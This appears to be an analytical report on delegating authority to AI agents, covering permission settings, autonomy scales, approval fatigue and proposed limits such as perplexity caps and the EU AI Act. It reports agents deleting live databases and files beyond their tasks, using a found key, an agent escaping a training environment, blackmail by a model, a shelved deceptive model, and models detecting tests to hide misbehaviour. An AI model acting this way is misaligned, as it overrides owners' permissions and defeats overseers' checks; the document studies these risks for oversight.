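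The other prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Existing tests provide little evidence on this. In one that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, researchers asked people whether they had changed their minds, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity. Giving up £20 is very different from handing over a company's passwords. Researchers can't ethically trick people into ruinous decisions, so records of real fraud may be better evidence.

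A more direct test would change one factor at a time. Researchers could put models of increasing capability into the same simulated company with the same few permissions, then record how much each one came to control and how. More capable models should gain little until someone gives them more authority if Patel is right, but should gain more even with the same permissions if Aguirre is right. The test would be imperfect because simulated colleagues may be easier to fool than real ones and the models might recognise the simulation.

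None of these tests would detect gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if AI systems never exceeded their permissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* lists what Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to work on: distinguishing useful assistance from the displacement of human influence, finding the thresholds beyond which people's influence is critically weak, and measuring which remedies work. One simple indicator would be how long people take to resume a task they have delegated. A company could run its purchasing without AI for a week every year and record how long the staff needed to get orders moving again. If that time kept growing, the company would be losing its ability to take back authority over purchasing, even if the AI had never made a bad purchase.

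## How does delegating authority to an AI system change the risk?

The more authority people delegate to an AI system, the harder it is to take back. A company that lets an agent reorder printer paper can end the arrangement in a minute, while one that has handed over all its purchasing may be unable to. But the total amount of authority is a crude measure, because authority has several parts that people can set separately.

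### The parts of authority

A cautious company might set them like this for a purchasing agent:

| Part of authority | Setting |
|---|---|
| Which actions the agent may take | Order stationery from existing suppliers |
| How large the actions may be | Up to $200 an order and $1,000 a day |
| How reversible they must be | Only goods that the supplier will take back |
| How long someone has to intervene | Each order waits an hour before it goes out |
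| Who can withdraw the authority | The office manager or the finance director |

Suppose a fault makes the agent place the same $200 order once a minute, and the office manager notices after half an hour. With no daily limit or waiting time, the agent has spent $200 × 30 = $6,000. If the supplier takes back 80 per cent of the goods, the company loses $1,200. The $1,000 daily limit would have reduced the loss to $200, the same as if the manager had noticed after 5 minutes. The one-hour wait would have prevented the loss, because the manager would have cancelled the orders before any went out.

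A loose limit on one part of an agent's authority can be tolerable if another limit is strict. For example, a high spending limit is fairly safe when every purchase can be returned. But even a low spending limit doesn't stop an agent from e-mailing the customer list to a stranger, which costs nothing and can't be undone.

### Who still holds the authority?

In Ferreira's theory, the last row of the table is decisive because an agent counts as delegated only while somebody holds a revocable mandate over it. The mandate records the agent's goal, the scope and duration of its authority, how much risk it may take, and any other constraints. By this test, most self-driving cars are delegated even though people call them autonomous, because the owner chooses the destination and can override the trip.

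Agents can pass work to other agents, and Ferreira adds the rule that an agent can give another agent no more authority than it has itself. If the purchasing agent may spend $200 an order and asks a second agent to negotiate with suppliers, it can let the second agent spend $150 but not $300. If the finance department has also banned new suppliers, the ban applies to both agents, because an action needs permission from everyone with authority over it.

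Ferreira also distinguishes doing a poor job within one's authority from exceeding it. The first is *agency loss*:

agency loss = value of the best action the mandate allows − value of the action taken

Both values are judged by the mandate's purpose. If the best permitted order is worth $100 to the company and the agent places one worth $70, the loss is $30. If the agent instead breaks its spending limit to get a bargain worth $150, the formula would give a loss of −$50, a better score than any permitted order could get, so Ferreira excludes such cases and scores them as violations. That seems right. A company sets a limit because it can't tell in advance which breaches will turn out well.

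For anyone worried about accidents, the theory's weakness is that it covers whether someone can revoke the mandate but not how quickly. An agent that can wipe a database in seconds still counts as delegated even if the only person who could stop it is asleep.

### Two scales of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by how much they leave for the user to do. In its hypothetical example, an agent with the same model, tools and computer is asked at every level for the same report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

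| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work, and asks the agent for help with parts of it |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for advice, and the user can comment but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for something consequential |
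| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read a log or press an emergency off-switch |

The agent's ability stays the same from one row to the next, so its developer chooses the level of autonomy. That level is also separate from what the agent can access. An agent that has only a calculator might run all day unsupervised, with a lot of autonomy but very little danger.

That example also shows that the levels describe how involved the user is but not what happens if the agent gets something wrong. The levels can also exaggerate differences in risk. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that needs only a user's quick approval to do the same.

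*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by six ExxonMobil employees, presents a scheme that takes account of consequences. It rates each AI system twice, once for what the system can do and once for what the company allows it to do. The paper compares this with employment, where someone may be able to do a task and still need permission.

| Capability | Most autonomy the company may allow |
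|---|---|
| C1: recognises patterns or returns a result when called | A1: a person starts every task |
| C2: reasons well enough to advise | A2: the system advises and people act |
| C3: plans and uses tools to complete a task | A3: the system acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to reverse them or some other means of limiting the damage |
| C4: works out the steps towards a goal | A4: people set the goal and limits but don't approve the steps |
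| C5: runs a whole operation and adapts | A5: people set policies in advance |

Reviewers start at the highest level that the system's capability allows and ask whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider the next level down, and so on. A system that is too risky even at A1 has to be redesigned.

ExxonMobil uses one such system to repair gaps in data from drilling sensors. When someone asks it to find and fix the gaps, a supervising program calls one agent to locate them, another to work out the cause from the logs, and a third to start a repair job. Each agent is only C3, but together they can pursue a goal through several stages, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4. Reviewers who rated the agents one at a time would have missed this combined capability. The company nevertheless holds the system at A3 and has a person approve consequential repairs, because a badly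 judged repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on.

A second system helps engineers work through about 20,000 reports a year from oil and gas fields. It is C3, but the company only lets it give advice, because nobody can undo a bad choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

These examples show that a large company can keep a system below its technical limit. Zheng and colleagues give no figures for the errors this has prevented, so we can't tell how much safer it makes the system. The ceilings are also too simple. A thermostat is C1 at best, and the table allows C1 systems to run only when a person calls them, but thermostats run all day without being called and do no harm. MCAS also ran without being called, contrary to the same rule, and people died. The two systems differ in what they control, which a capability rating doesn't measure. Zheng and colleagues partly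 recognise this when they write that a less capable system may have more freedom if its scope is tight enough.

### Why a better agent can cost more

Doing well at one level is the usual argument for moving up to the next. That can increase the expected harm even if the agent really has improved:

expected loss per day = number of actions × error rate × loss per error

A more reliable agent can lose its owner more money if the owner gives it more authority. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and each error loses $100. Its errors cost the owner 1,000 × 0.01 × 100 = $1,000 a day. Its successor takes the same number of actions but gets only 0.1 per cent wrong, so the owner trusts it with bigger decisions, where each error loses $5,000. Its errors cost 1,000 × 0.001 × 5,000 = $5,000 a day. With the old permissions, they would have cost $100 a day.

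The owner might still be right to do this. If the bigger decisions bring in an extra $10 each, the owner gains an extra $10,000 a day, which more than covers the extra $4,000 in losses. It's a different matter if the losses fall on customers, who had no say in the decision and get none of the gains.

The result also depends on how many of the decisions are big. If only 5 per cent are, and the agent errs equally often on both kinds, the average error costs 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 5,000 = $345. At about one error a day, the successor's errors cost about $345 a day, much less than the old agent's. They continue to cost less until about 18 per cent of its decisions are big. A company that upgrades its agent and widens its permissions a little probably ends up safer. The danger is in widening them as fast as the agent's reputation improves.

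Rare errors are also harder to detect in a trial. Suppose a third agent gets one action in 100,000 wrong, with $500,000 at stake each time. Its expected loss is still $5,000 a day, but it makes an error only once every 100 days on average. The probability that a 60-day trial passes without an error is 0.99999⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent, so the owner would probably conclude that the agent loses no money. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that organisations will extend authority only to systems that have earned it, because a clean record on small decisions is good evidence against frequent errors but not against rare, enormous ones.

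### Agents that deleted what they could reach

In April 2026, a coding agent using one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models was doing a routine job at a start-up called PocketOS when it found a key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the live database and deleted it in 9 seconds, and the backups were lost too (Smith, 2026, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*). *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) gives the same time.

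Three months later, Claude Opus 5 destroyed another developer's live database after mistaking it for a test copy. Backups saved only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026). The title, which translates as "The database is destroyed. I am to blame," quotes the agent's report.

In October, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of an entire television series weeks before its release. The team had given the agent access to its production server and left it unsupervised, and lost months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

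None of these reports mentions an outside attacker, and there is little sign in them that the agents had a lasting wrong goal. Opus 5 announced what it had done, while a system with something to hide would have had reason to keep quiet. That isn't conclusive, but a mix-up between two databases explains the case well enough.

More capability would help prevent this kind of mix-up, because a better model would be more likely to check which database it was connected to. But the developer could have got the same protection from a login that worked only on the test copy, without having to trust the model's judgement. Antipov draws a similar lesson about the risk of granting unlimited rights.

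The PocketOS case is less straightforward because the agent's capability was part of the problem. A weaker program would probably not have recognised what the key was for, but the agent did and used it, on a task that evidently didn't call for deleting anything. The key gave it access to the live database, so nobody had to grant it authority over it.

In all three cases, deletion was fast and at least partly irreversible, so a supervisor would have had to step in before it began. Another developer alleges that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). At that rate, someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600 files.

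It is hard to say how common this is. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, so it has a reason to look hard for such cases, but companies also have reason to keep quiet about them. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble over the same period.

### The Binance theft

In the most expensive incident of 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) describes months of infiltration beforehand. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) summarises Binance's account: before the theft, the hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own AI tools. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft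 to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) says internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of the engineers who looked after the exchange's wallets.

As far as anyone has reported, the AI tool didn't make a mistake the way Opus 5 did, and it had no aim of its own that conflicted with Binance's. The thieves supplied the goal, and the tool contributed its position inside the company. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports a cyber-security expert's view that Binance's own AI tools became part of the attack, and that this exposed failures in how workplaces secure AI.

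In Ferreira's theory, an agent should treat a request from someone with no authority over it as information, not as an instruction. This rule is sensible, but it depends on knowing who is asking. If a request comes from a real employee's computer, an AI tool may be unable to detect that a thief is typing it. Anyone who takes over an employee's account can, in practice, use the employee's AI tools to do whatever those tools are permitted to do. Each tool that a company connects to its systems therefore gives attackers another possible way in, however well the tool behaves.

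Binance had some time to react, since the unauthorised withdrawals went on for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). The average loss was more than $26 million a minute. An automatic limit of $100 million an hour would have held the total to about $400 million, provided that the thieves couldn't switch it off from the systems they had already entered. Binance withdrew the affected engineers' credentials and rebuilt its systems only after the theft, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). Binance also said that it had replenished 98 per cent of the affected assets by 31 October, which protected its customers but doesn't mean that the thieves gave anything back.

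### How often do people check?

Asking a person to approve each action is the commonest safeguard, and there is now quite good evidence about how people use it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving anything in about 20 per cent of their sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, this rose to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people keep supervising as they gain experience, but shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

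This is a reasonable way to supervise work that goes wrong slowly. It would have done nothing for PocketOS.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. Only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample alone. Claude classified the actions, and it couldn't see whether anyone reviewed the work later. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks, where it would have been more useful, than on the simplest (67 per cent against 87 per cent).

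Being involved doesn't guarantee that a person is paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant requests stop looking closely at what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 per cent if only 3 requests in 100 were bad.

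A better test includes requests that people ought to refuse. Anthropic ran such a test, and a vendor's blog, Hyrax, gives the results. Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and didn't get worse as the session went on.

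We can apply these rates to the agent that costs $5,000 a day if we assume its errors are about as easy to spot as the commands in the test.

| Who checks each action | Share of errors caught | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $5,000 |
| A person who has already answered 50 requests | 5% | $4,750 |
| A person, on average | 13.6% | $4,320 |
| The classifier | 89% | $550 |

With 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day, the person would get past 50 requests in under half an hour.

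Anthropic made the classifier and sells the product, so it benefits from this comparison, and testers may care less about a practice project than about their own work. Neither factor easily explains a gap this large. But replacing the person with a classifier delegates the supervision to another AI system, and if the agent and the classifier have the same blind spot, they will fail on the same action.

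The same data suggest that human review may be more useful for plans than for individual actions. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. People can read a plan and form an opinion about it, but they usually can't do that with a request to run a single command, especially after dozens of such requests.

Writing rules for an agent in advance worked surprisingly badly in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions by an agent, seven of which overreached. Those who judged each action as it came up approved 40 per cent of the overreaching ones. In the first randomised sample, people who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who judged every action. Only 16 people in that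 sample wrote rules, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. The rules may have done worse because it is hard to foresee what an agent will try.

People who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. They were checking the code but not what the agent did along the way, and actions such as reading a file of passwords leave no trace in the code.

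Wu and colleagues also found no sign that people who give agents more freedom compensate with other precautions. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. The 73 per cent who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful than the rest, by 70 per cent to 43. This difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests that it isn't only because heavy users hear about more problems. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey.

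The survey relies on self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to represent all developers, but its results are consistent with the tests. They also undermine any scale based on the user's role. A level 4 user approves consequential actions, but one who approves them all without reading has no more influence than a level 5 observer, while still being responsible for the approvals. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem and suggests that a misaligned agent could exploit it by gradually getting an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

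Software that learns from its users could widen its own authority without being misaligned. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer agents' requests. They warn that a person who keeps clicking "approve" may be tired, so a program shouldn't treat fifty approvals as a settled preference. If it does, it will give itself more authority based on approvals that the person didn't really think about.

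### What permissions can't do

Permissions limit an AI system only to the extent that something enforces them. The Mythos 5 test and the PocketOS deletion both went beyond anything a person had authorised. In *Smart AI Agents and Data Security*, way0utwest (2026) lists other cases from this year in which agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside organisations, and remarks that a bored human hacker with a found or guessed password would have done the same.

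Refusals can also be hard to enforce. If a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder with one command, the agent may reasonably infer that the command was the problem and look for another. A more resourceful agent will find more alternatives, so the user has to say more exactly what was wrong with the first command. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

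The same permission also allows more as the system improves. Permission to read a company's code used to mean permission to find bugs in it, but it also let the PocketOS agent find a key and, in effect, use it. A program that fills in templates can do little with permission to send e-mail, but Claude Opus 4 needed no other permission for blackmail. Ferreira argues more generally that greater capability widens the consequences when an agent departs from its mandate.

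Companies should therefore review an agent's permissions when they replace its model, even if the permissions haven't changed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests a similar approach using certificates. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates, and the certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's model, tools or operating environment. This would catch upgrades, but a developer that improves its model every few weeks would spend a lot of time on paperwork.

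Limits that are safe for one agent may also be too loose for a thousand. If each agent may spend $200 an order without approval, a thousand can spend $200,000 at once, and copies of one model may well make the same mistake at the same time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that even quite limited systems can be hard to control at that scale, or when they feed into important decisions. A company that wants to limit its total loss has to set a limit for all its agents together.

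These are all arguments for tighter permissions, but commercial pressure favours looser ones. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which the classifier does most of the checking, the default for several of its Claude Code plans. It reports that business users who adopt auto mode complete about 25 per cent more changes to their software. Keener or more skilled teams may have adopted it first, in which case the mode itself accounts for less of the increase. Even so, a manager who hears that a rival is getting that much more done is unlikely to wait for a controlled trial before adopting it.

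In this case, going faster may also be safer, if the classifier catches six times as many dangerous commands as a person does. The choice is harder when a company can gain speed only by giving an agent access to something that nobody can restore. The company gets the 25 per cent gain every month and may never suffer a loss, but if it does, the loss may take only nine seconds.

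## Should safety rules limit capability, goals or authority?

A manager who loosens an agent's permissions to keep up with a rival might welcome a rule that also applies to the rival. Companies and governments proposed several such rules in the autumn of 2026. Some would limit a model's capability, some set standards for its behavior, and others limit what people may let it do.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

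On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

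Altman and Brockman don't think good goals would be enough to keep AI under control. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Aguirre illustrates the same problem with a slow chief executive whose staff are all loyal. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the proposal is for a series of checkpoints rather than a ban.

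Developers have to share the limits because one that holds back alone can fall behind. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models when one of its agents escaped from an isolated training environment in September, and lost ground to competitors.

Downes's short commentary, also titled *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, since Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The best reply to him is that companies can't agree on a numerical limit until they agree on what to measure, and OpenAI has at least suggested a measure.

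### How to compute perplexity

The measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It is measured after *pretraining*, the stage in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text.

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Testers take text that the model has not seen, note the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next, and compute

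loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had given equal probability to four tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Better prediction also allows better compression. Four equally likely options take two bits to distinguish, so this model could store the text in about two bits per token, while a model with a perplexity of 2 would need only one bit. Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training such a compressor, and that anyone who wants to follow AI progress should therefore follow the compressor.

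Comparing perplexity across companies takes some care because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one splits them into 250 tokens, its average loss is 2 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other uses 200 tokens, its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.5 for both. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test texts.

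Progress that perplexity doesn't measure is harder to deal with. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, in OpenAI's figures, perplexity differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, they would have restricted very little of what OpenAI released until late 2025. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected the older scores for a change in tokens. Since GPT-5.3, however, perplexity has been falling quickly again, so a limit set now would restrict more.

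### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

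*Reinforcement learning* is the later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for things like solving problems and writing working code. It can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit would leave untouched. He used 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so

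share of progress that would continue = 6.9 / 13.3 = 52%

with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over neatly to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and probably wouldn't manage that, because companies would move money and researchers into reinforcement learning.

Larsen and colleagues point out that a model which never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch such a crude way of gaming the measure. A milder version might be to make a model give one common word, which makes up 1 per cent of the text, a probability of one in a million instead of a half. The loss would rise by 0.01 × ln(500,000), or about 0.13, and the perplexity by about 14 per cent.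 That could hide a real improvement of the same size in a model that had lost almost no capability. Some changes that raise perplexity also have legitimate uses, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, so auditors might not agree on what counts as cheating.

Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on capability could make goals worse by pushing companies towards reinforcement learning. The program that put a bucket over its head learned to do so because developers rewarded the wrong thing. A company that had used up its pretraining allowance would have to get more of its progress from rewards, and would have more chances to reward the wrong thing.

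Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. On Ivanov's figures, a one-year limit would hold back about 6.4 points of progress. When the limit ended, or if someone broke it or stole the methods, a company might recover most of those points in a single training run. Larsen and colleagues call this an *overhang*.

They favour the limit anyway, provided that an outside body enforces it. Nearly every way of slowing AI down creates an overhang, but the delay is still useful unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. They expect people to notice blatant cheating and amend the standard. They treat reinforcement learning as a reason to add more limits, starting with one on research into pretraining methods. This seems right as a defence of perplexity as one measure among several. They concede that perplexity is not enough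 on its own, and Pachocki himself proposed combining it with other measurements.

### The EU's computing threshold

The European Union's AI Act already uses a simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act doesn't cap training computation, but above this threshold the developer must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

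A developer can work out its position before training begins, which isn't possible with perplexity. The usual approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and fall under the stricter rules, though the two models would be hard to tell apart in use.

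The bigger problem is that the same amount of computing produces more capability every year. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, so we can't tell from this which of those models its rules cover. But California's 2025 law on frontier models set its threshold at 10²⁶, and many leading models may be below that.

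Developers can also make a model more capable without adding to the training total by letting it reason for longer when people use it. However, the Act allows exceptions in both directions. A developer may argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission may designate a smaller model after considering factors including its test results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The threshold is an inexpensive and reasonably good way for officials to decide which models to look at first.

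### Rules about how a model behaves

Nobody can confidently determine a model's goals by inspecting it, so rules about goals are in practice rules about conduct. OpenAI publishes such rules in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganised them around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

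OpenAI bases its approach on faithfulness to human intent. Within boundaries that OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value, and it should usually treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. Suppose a company tells an agent to cancel every subscription that nobody has used this month. That includes the backup service, which is needed only when something breaks, but the company plainly wouldn't want it cancelled. OpenAI made the change because it thinks more capable models need judgement when instructions aren't enough.

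A document like this has an effect only if the company acts when a model falls short of it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

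That decision depended on how the model behaved. A limit on capability would have stopped any model above a certain level, however honest it was. Yet in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied the highest score so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* If GPT-6.1's capability had been the obstacle, it should have prevented the release of its successor too. One of the reported faults, straying outside authorised tasks, concerned authority, but OpenAI found it by watching what the model did, not by checking what it had permission to do.

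Conduct tests measure how often a model misbehaves in the situations that testers think of. The measured rate can be far too low if the model can detect tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test but otherwise misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs. If it detects 90 per cent of tests, testers will record misbehaviour in 0.1 × 10 = 1 per cent of runs, a tenth of the rate they should expect in real use. Training the model until it passes could remove the misbehaviour or just make the model better at detecting tests, and the score would improve either way.

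Users can get around a conduct rule by splitting a harmful job into requests that each look innocent, or by putting the goal in an outside program and using the model only to predict what will work. Companies can do so more easily. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as a pass, and another company with the same control could quietly choose an easier standard. OpenAI did at least give up a planned release, which is better evidence of good faith than a published list of values.

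Supporters of conduct rules can reply that only the model is present at every decision. No list of permissions will mention the backup service, but a model that understands why people want records kept has some chance of handling such a case correctly even if nobody foresaw it.

### Microsoft's code and Nadella's insider

Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is also a set of rules for models, but it mainly concerns authority. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Under this code, an agent that found a key to the live database while doing a routine job would have to leave the key alone, even if it couldn't finish the job otherwise.

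Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published, but plans to have a revised version guide its development work from 2027. Even then, the code would work only as well as the training. A model that has learned to accept shutdown is safer than one that hasn't, but this is still a matter of how the model behaves, and people would have to test for it, with all the difficulties of testing behavior.

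In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that companies should treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). This approach doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Banks similarly apply trading limits to all their traders, so they don't have to decide whether a particular trader is honest.

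The comparison suits the Binance theft, in which the thieves used one of the company's own AI tools, better than it suits faster accidents. A human insider takes long enough to do damage that a colleague may notice, but the agent at PocketOS needed nine seconds. The company has to block fast, irreversible actions in advance.

Limits on authority are the easiest to check. An auditor can read an agent's permissions, attempt a forbidden action with the agent's login and see whether the system blocks it, all without knowing how intelligent the agent is or what its goals are. But the check doesn't show what a more intelligent agent could do with the actions it is still allowed, and the auditor has to repeat it whenever the permissions change.

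### The EU's high-risk uses

The AI Act also has rules that depend on what people use a system for, regardless of how much computing went into training it. They cover high-risk uses such as hiring, policing, running critical infrastructure and deciding who gets public benefits. Systems with these uses need risk management, automatic records and human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to override or stop it, and they must be aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output.

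These duties were due to apply by now, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review).

The Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, a description that fits Australia's Robodebt scheme. But the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's division of yearly income by 26 was such a rule. A similar European scheme would therefore probably be exempt, while a more sophisticated program that made fewer mistakes would have to comply. Knight's router and MCAS also followed fixed rules. A law about AI can't reasonably cover every program, but this gap matters if authority is the main source of danger.

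A company could also evade the duties by describing its system as preparing a decision that a person then makes. The Act exempts some preparatory work, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the person considers the recommendation or merely signs it. In Anthropic's test, people who approved an agent's commands one at a time blocked under 14 per cent of the dangerous ones. The law's defenders can answer that a court can still use the signature to identify whom to hold responsible, and that records of every decision would show if an official had approved 10,000 debts without changing one.

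### Human involvement in military decisions

The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems, where the authority at stake is greatest. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America) reports that no written statement from the talks included that commitment. In its own account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

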